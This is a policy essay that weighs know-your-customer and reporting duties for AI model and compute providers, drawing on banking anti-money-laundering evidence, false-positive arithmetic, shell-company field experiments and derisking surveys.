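In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against extending know-your-customer (KYC) duties across the AI industry. It considered a hypothetical law requiring AI companies to monitor customers engaged in "cyber-related activity". Cato argued that such a law would have no clear boundary, since routine software maintenance could count. Companies that feared penalties would report every borderline case, and security firms might avoid the field or move to unmonitored models. Cato would first try heavier penalties for cybercrime, better-funded enforcement and support for good security practice.

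Cato's main warning comes from banking. It says that in a single year the Bank Secrecy Act cost $59 billion in compliance and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service. These figures are less damning than they look, because they leave out investigations by every other agency and include automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which have no obvious counterpart in AI. But Congress found in 2001 that the volume of reports was interfering with law enforcement, so the risk of overwhelming investigators is real.

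Cato's argument about evasion is stronger. In its example, two people make the same request to map a network's exposed services, one to test a rural hospital's defences and the other as part of a ransomware gang. If the provider asks what they are doing, the tester tells the truth and the criminal lies. Criminals can also spread their work across several accounts and providers, or run a freely downloadable model on their own hardware. Cato concludes that KYC would do more to pick out candid customers than to detect crime.

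It also warns that records of which systems each customer is testing would show a thief where to find weak points, and that these records would exist only because the law required them. The second claim is overstated, because Anthropic already chooses to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, though a law modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act might extend this to five years and attach a verified name to every file.

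The best reply to Cato is that when two requests are identical, as in its own example, the provider needs information about the senders to decide which to answer. Without it, the provider must refuse both or help both. The hospital's tester can also support her story by naming an employer that has existed for years and showing the hospital's written permission, which the provider can check by telephoning the hospital. The gang would have to forge all this or steal someone's identity, which some gangs will manage but many will not. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, similarly argues that it would be unreasonable to give a genuine security firm and an unknown organisation in North Korea the same access to a model that finds flaws in banks' software.

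This reply supports checks only on customers who want a few dangerous capabilities, similar to those OpenAI already runs. Cato's position is similar, since it accepts that KYC may be "particularly compelling" when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. The remaining disagreement is about how many people and capabilities such a rule should cover, and whether it should be compulsory.

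Freely downloadable models are the hardest problem for supporters of checks. The Mondaq article on GPT-5.6 puts the gap between Chinese and American models at months, and a criminal who fails an American company's check can wait for a Chinese model to catch up. BlueDot Impact answers that checks are useful while society adapts, and that companies can release a capability more widely once it is no longer dangerous. A few months' delay is worth having if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before criminals can exploit them. But a law based on this argument would need a way to remove capabilities from the list of those that require checks, or companies would keep checking customers' identities for capabilities that anyone could download for free.

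## How each standard affects errors, costs and incentives

Any check on customers will miss some criminals and stop some honest people. A law's knowledge standard affects how many of each, because it determines how strong the evidence must be before a firm has to act. Probably only a tiny fraction of most AI companies' customers are malicious, so even an accurate check will flag mostly honest people.

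### How much a warning proves

As an illustration, suppose a model provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious. Its software flags 90 per cent of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 malicious customers (100 × 0.9) and 9,999 honest ones (999,900 × 0.01), so only about 0.9 per cent of flagged customers are malicious (90 ÷ 10,089).

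The provider then runs a second check of the same quality on everyone it has flagged. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second flags 81 of the 90 malicious customers and about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. The chance that a customer flagged twice is malicious is therefore 81 ÷ 181, or about 45 per cent. The provider then asks these 181 customers what they are doing. Suppose half of the malicious ones refuse to answer but only 5 per cent of the honest ones do. On average, 40.5 malicious customers and five honest ones refuse, so the chance that a customer who refuses is malicious is 40.5 ÷ 45.5, or about 89 per cent.

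| Stage | Malicious | Honest | Chance that a customer is malicious | Standard probably met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | None |
| Flagged once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | Enough to justify questions |
| Flagged twice | 81 | 100 | 45% | Reasonable grounds to suspect; recklessness, if staff see the risk and ignore it |
| Flagged twice and refuses to answer | 40.5 | 5 | 89% | More likely than not; high probability, if staff realise it |

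The last column is a judgement, because the law sets no percentages for these standards. A 0.9 per cent chance is far below "more likely than not", but asking a customer questions costs little. If the second check costs $200 per customer, the provider spends about $2 million on 10,089 checks and finds 81 malicious customers, or about $25,000 for each one found. The check is worthwhile if the average attack does more damage than that. A single flag might even amount to "suspicion" in English law, which Mondaq's *Wire debates Law Commission proposals on suspicious activity reporting* defines as a "more than fanciful" possibility.

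At a probability of 45 per cent, a reasonable person would suspect the customer, but the evidence would fall just short of the "more likely than not" test that BIS proposed in 2004. At 89 per cent, the evidence meets the high-probability standard if someone at the company understands what the results mean together.

Whether the provider "should have known" depends on which of these steps a careful firm would have taken. A provider that stopped after the first flag could be liable for what a $200 check and a simple question would have revealed. But half of the malicious customers answer the question, presumably with a lie. About 30 per cent (40.5 ÷ 135.5) of the twice-flagged customers who answer are malicious, and the provider could fairly argue that reasonable inquiry would not have exposed them.

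The jump to 45 per cent depends heavily on the second check being independent of the first. Two programs that read the same requests tend to make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the honest customers that the first had flagged, instead of 1 per cent, the chance would rise only to about 4 per cent. A phone call to a customer's employer is therefore likely to be more useful than another classifier.

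The chance that a flagged customer is malicious also depends on which customers the provider checks. If 1 per cent of applicants for a powerful hacking tool are malicious, an applicant flagged once by the same software has about a 48 per cent chance of being malicious.

A refusal to answer is weak evidence by itself when malicious customers are rare. For a customer with no flags, it would raise the chance that the customer is malicious only from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. BIS's 2026 presumption of knowledge when a data centre refuses to answer applies to a much smaller group, in which large Chinese customers may be fairly common. But even if data centres with such a customer are ten times likelier to refuse, about 29 per cent of data centres in the group would need to have one for a refusal alone to indicate an 80 per cent chance of such a customer.

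### What a firm gains by not looking, or by refusing

The table also shows how many more honest customers the provider loses under a stricter standard. If it cuts off only the customers who fail both checks and refuse to answer, it stops about 40 attackers and loses five honest customers. If it cuts off everyone who fails both checks, it stops about 40 more attackers and loses 95 more honest customers, or roughly two for each additional attacker. If it cuts customers off at the first flag, it stops only nine more attackers and loses another 9,899 honest customers, or about 1,100 for each additional attacker.

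A provider mainly considers its own costs, so it does not weigh attackers against honest customers in this way. Under an actual-knowledge rule, monitoring creates liability. Recent lawsuits against OpenAI are an example. They concern a shooter who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also allege that the company's safety team recommended telling the police, that its leaders overruled the team and closed the account, and that the shooter then opened another.

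British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The province alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for reporting credible and imminent threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). OpenAI denies that the people who make these decisions neglect safety, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

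The plaintiffs still have to prove their case, but their best evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety system. A company that had never looked for violent plans would have no such records, although victims could still argue that it should have looked. Other companies might respond to the lawsuits by reviewing fewer flags, or by reporting many more users to the police. So far the risk of liability has not stopped companies from monitoring. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year.

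Under an objective rule, ignorance does not protect a provider from liability, but the provider has a reason to drop customers who are probably honest. Suppose it expects to pay $1 million for each malicious customer it serves. If a flagged customer has a 0.9 per cent chance of being malicious, keeping that customer has an expected cost of about $8,900. Spending $200 on a second check and keeping only those who pass reduces the expected liability to about $900, because the check misses about one in ten malicious customers. The check is therefore worth running only for customers whose business is worth more than about $1,100. A subscriber who pays $20 a month is not worth that much, so the provider closes the account. If all flagged customers were subscribers like this, the provider would turn away 111 honest people for every malicious one.

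Strict liability makes this problem worse, because careful checking does not improve a provider's defence. A high-probability standard has the opposite effect. A provider could keep a customer with a 45 per cent chance of being malicious, and would have some reason not to ask a question that might raise the figure to 89 per cent. Export controls reduce that incentive by letting officials treat an ignored red flag as evidence of knowledge.

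### Testing whether firms ask

These calculations assume that firms respond sensibly to risk and reward. The best test of that assumption is a series of experiments on firms that set up companies for other people. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They asked for shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money or property. International standards require these firms to identify each company's beneficial owner.

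The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their legal liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality and added details to some emails to suggest corruption or terrorism. They counted a firm as compliant if it required a certified copy of photo identification, such as a passport, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy.

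Findley, Gullo and colleagues' later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), gives results for 7,146 approaches to firms in 2010 and 2011. Firms did not reply to 4,365 and refused 747. They asked for identification in 1,418 cases and offered a company without asking for any in 616, so 22 per cent of the replies broke the most basic identity rule. Among American firms the figure was 42 per cent (274 of 660 replies). On average, a buyer would have had to approach about 11 firms worldwide to get an untraceable company, but more than 25 in offshore financial centres.

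*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that warning signs did not make firms more careful. When an email suggested corruption, fewer firms replied, but the compliance rate also fell. Offering to pay extra reduced compliance too, and mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

Strict laws did not guarantee compliance either. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Official grades for how well each country's laws met the international standard on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in firms' compliance. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries and responded more to reminders about the rules, possibly because rich countries had put tax havens under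 heavy pressure to reform. The 2022 paper used a broader index of countries' laws, which explained more of the variation, but still only 17 per cent.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after another decade of new rules. Firms offered to supply a company without requiring identification in 10 per cent of approaches, up from 8.7 per cent in the first round. Full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, but refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The two rounds covered different groups of firms, so these changes do not prove that compliance got worse, though they make it hard to argue that it improved.

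A related experiment tested banks, which have far more supervision. The researchers formed real shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks barely distinguished between them. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which is hard to explain if banks weigh each customer's risk against the reward. The researchers suggest that banks follow habits and standard procedures instead.

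The results probably apply best to AI resellers. Like the firms that sell shell companies, resellers may be small, numerous and largely unsupervised, and each gains from a sale while someone else bears most of the harm. The results are a poorer guide to the big AI companies. If a large provider's sign-up page is programmed to require a passport, it will require one from everybody, and no salesman can waive the requirement to win a customer. But the page will also treat a suspicious applicant like any other unless the provider designs it to detect warning signs.

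AI companies can also observe their customers after the sale, which a firm that sells shell companies usually cannot do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the records that AI platforms already keep. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can opt for a service with no data retention. A provider may therefore still catch a criminal who gets past sign-up, unless it has agreed not to keep that customer's logs.

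The experiments tested whether firms carry out identity checks, not whether the checks stop criminals. Regulators could test AI sellers the same way, by sending a few hundred emails from invented customers to see which resellers ask for identification and whether they notice a red flag, without inspecting their files.

### When banks drop whole groups of customers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has evidence on the opposite error. It surveyed banks about "derisking", which means limiting services or dropping customers without credible evidence of wrongdoing, for reasons that include avoiding trouble with regulators. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimates that 80 per cent of banks operating near the Mexican border limited or did not offer accounts for certain high-risk types of customer because those customers attracted more attention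 from regulators. The estimate has a margin of error of 11 percentage points, and fewer than half of the surveyed banks responded.

Some banks described a calculation much like the one in the example. One had stopped serving money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, because it wanted to look good to its regulator and saw "very little reward" in the risk. Another had dropped wholesalers that sold used clothing for export to Mexico because many people crossed the border to buy the clothes in cash, and the bank could not tell where the money came from. It made this decision without needing evidence that any particular wholesaler was laundering money.

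An estimated 80 per cent of the border banks had also closed accounts because customers did not respond adequately to requests for information. These closures were easier to justify, because an inadequate response is at least some evidence about the particular customer. In a separate survey, GAO found that 40 of 86 banks with money transmitters as customers had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering. Common reasons were missing information and the cost of compliance.

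The Treasury reached a similar conclusion in its 2023 strategy on derisking, which names profitability as the main factor, according to Thomson Reuters. Vixio's *High AML/CFT compliance costs and risks are most important causes of de-risking* quotes the strategy as saying that, for transmitters that send money to high-risk countries, the cost of due diligence "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts". In a speech about the strategy, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) warned that derisking can block humanitarian aid and make it harder for migrants to send money home.

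These findings can be reconciled with *Banking bad?*, in which banks hardly reacted to risk or money. A bank can refuse all money transmitters as a matter of policy and still fail to notice that a particular company's email hints at corruption. In both cases it is applying a general rule instead of judging the individual customer.

AI companies would have an even stronger reason than banks to drop customers who seem risky, since many of their customers pay very little. Security researchers, new companies and people from countries under suspicion would be the obvious groups to drop. This would usually harm them less than losing a bank account, because they could try another provider. Criminals could also switch providers, and if providers shared lists of suspects to prevent that, an honest customer on the list might be unable to find any provider.

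Little public data exists on how often AI companies refuse the wrong people. Of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, about 398,000 appealed, and it reversed about 42,000 bans. That is 11 per cent of the appeals but only 0.4 per cent of the bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because many honest users may have given up without appealing and many of those who lost their accounts had no grounds for appeal. The figures also cover every kind of violation, not only dangerous uses.

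### How much crime the rules prevent

The rules may stop too little crime for honest customers to accept these costs. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. By his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Official estimates are higher but still small. The United Nations put the share at 0.2 per cent worldwide in 2011, and Europol put it at 1.1 per cent in Europe in 2016, according to interest.co.nz.

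The main dispute is over what these percentages measure. The $3 trillion is a rough estimate because nobody can count hidden money, but even if the true figure were a third of that, the authorities would be intercepting only 0.3 per cent. A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out deterrence. If a drug dealer gives up a business because he can't bank the proceeds, the rules have worked even though the authorities have intercepted nothing. Comparing compliance costs with the money recovered therefore understates the rules' benefits.

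Pol also compared countries, and told RNZ (2018) that he found no material difference in interception between those that apply the rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, such as Britain, and those that do not, such as Australia. This comparison avoids judging the system by one worldwide total, but it still measures only interception, and the countries differ in many other ways. Suzanne Snively of Transparency International replied that it was unrealistic to expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the changes had at least raised awareness of corruption, which is a modest defence of such an expensive system. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, conclude that the system seems far from effective, but acknowledge that effectiveness is hard to measure.

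These percentages cannot be applied to AI, because a cyberattack leaves no pool of money from which to calculate an interception rate. The benefits of checking AI customers would come mostly from deterrence and delay, which the banking figures do not capture. Measurement is difficult here too, and for some methods even the error rates are missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from a data centre's power use. Without one, nobody can do the table's calculation for that method.

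### Ways to reduce the errors

If a safe harbour protected a provider that ran both checks and kept only the customers who passed, the remaining $900 of liability would disappear. The provider would then check any customer worth more than about $200, instead of $1,100. Even a subscriber paying $20 a month would exceed the new threshold after a year. But the protection has to be easy to use. Exporters expected to ignore the safe harbour that BIS proposed in 2004 because applying for a licence looked simpler.

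Britain offers protection case by case. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal property can report this and ask for consent to go ahead, as the Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019) explains. If the authorities refuse within seven days, they have a further 31 days to investigate, which a court can extend by up to 186 days. A similar procedure might suit a data centre negotiating a large contract, but it would be useless to a software company whose product stops working when it loses access to a model.

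Fixed checklists are cheaper than standards that rely on firms' judgement, and a firm knows when it has complied. But they have a poor reputation. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, complained in 2019 that banks' preventive measures too often become "a tick-box process". Criminals can also learn what is on the list. In the experiments, however, firms showed very little judgement. If somebody tests compliance, a short compulsory checklist may work better than a sophisticated duty to assess risk that firms don't carry out.

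Thresholds reduce errors by limiting the checks to a group in which malicious customers are more common or could do more damage. A capability threshold might cover only customers who want a model's most powerful hacking tools, like the applicants in the example for whom a single flag meant a 48 per cent chance of being malicious. The provider could also afford to spend far more than $200 on each of them. Everyone else would escape the check, including criminals who can do enough harm with an ordinary model.

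A volume threshold works better for compute providers, which can calculate each customer's volume from their own bills. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes calculating this by multiplying each chip's top speed by the share of that speed the customer uses, the number of seconds and the number of chips. For 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, this gives 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 2 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's AI order. Providers would report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They would probably also need to share information to catch customers who use several providers.

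The remaining option is to let providers report weak suspicions instead of acting on them. This works only if somebody can use the reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) showed mathematically that excessive fines for failing to report can lead banks to report so much that the authorities learn less. In the example, a provider that reported every customer at the first flag would send investigators 10,089 names, 90 of them correctly flagged. Waiting for the second check would reduce this to 181 names, 81 of them correctly flagged.

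British data suggest that over-reporting is a problem. In a Law Commission sample of reports in which firms had asked for consent, about 15 per cent did not meet even the "more than fanciful" test, and only slightly more than half showed reasonable grounds for suspicion. Many people believe that firms file many reports purely to protect themselves, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anti-money laundering law commission proposes reforms to the SARs regime* (2019). Some American banks told GAO that they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious.

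More pressure to report does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can see whether a bank is reporting sensibly, whereas a fine for missing a criminal only encourages it to report more. An AI reporting system would therefore need inspectors as well as penalties.

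Reporting also protects honest customers less than it seems to. An estimated 93 per cent of the border banks in GAO's survey had closed accounts because of suspicious activity reports. Of the 19 banks GAO interviewed, three generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, ranging from one to four. An AI provider would also be tempted to close the accounts it reports, because a report is written proof that it suspected the customer. If lawmakers want providers to report doubtful customers without cutting them off, they need to guarantee that a report cannot be used to show that the provider knew of any misuse.
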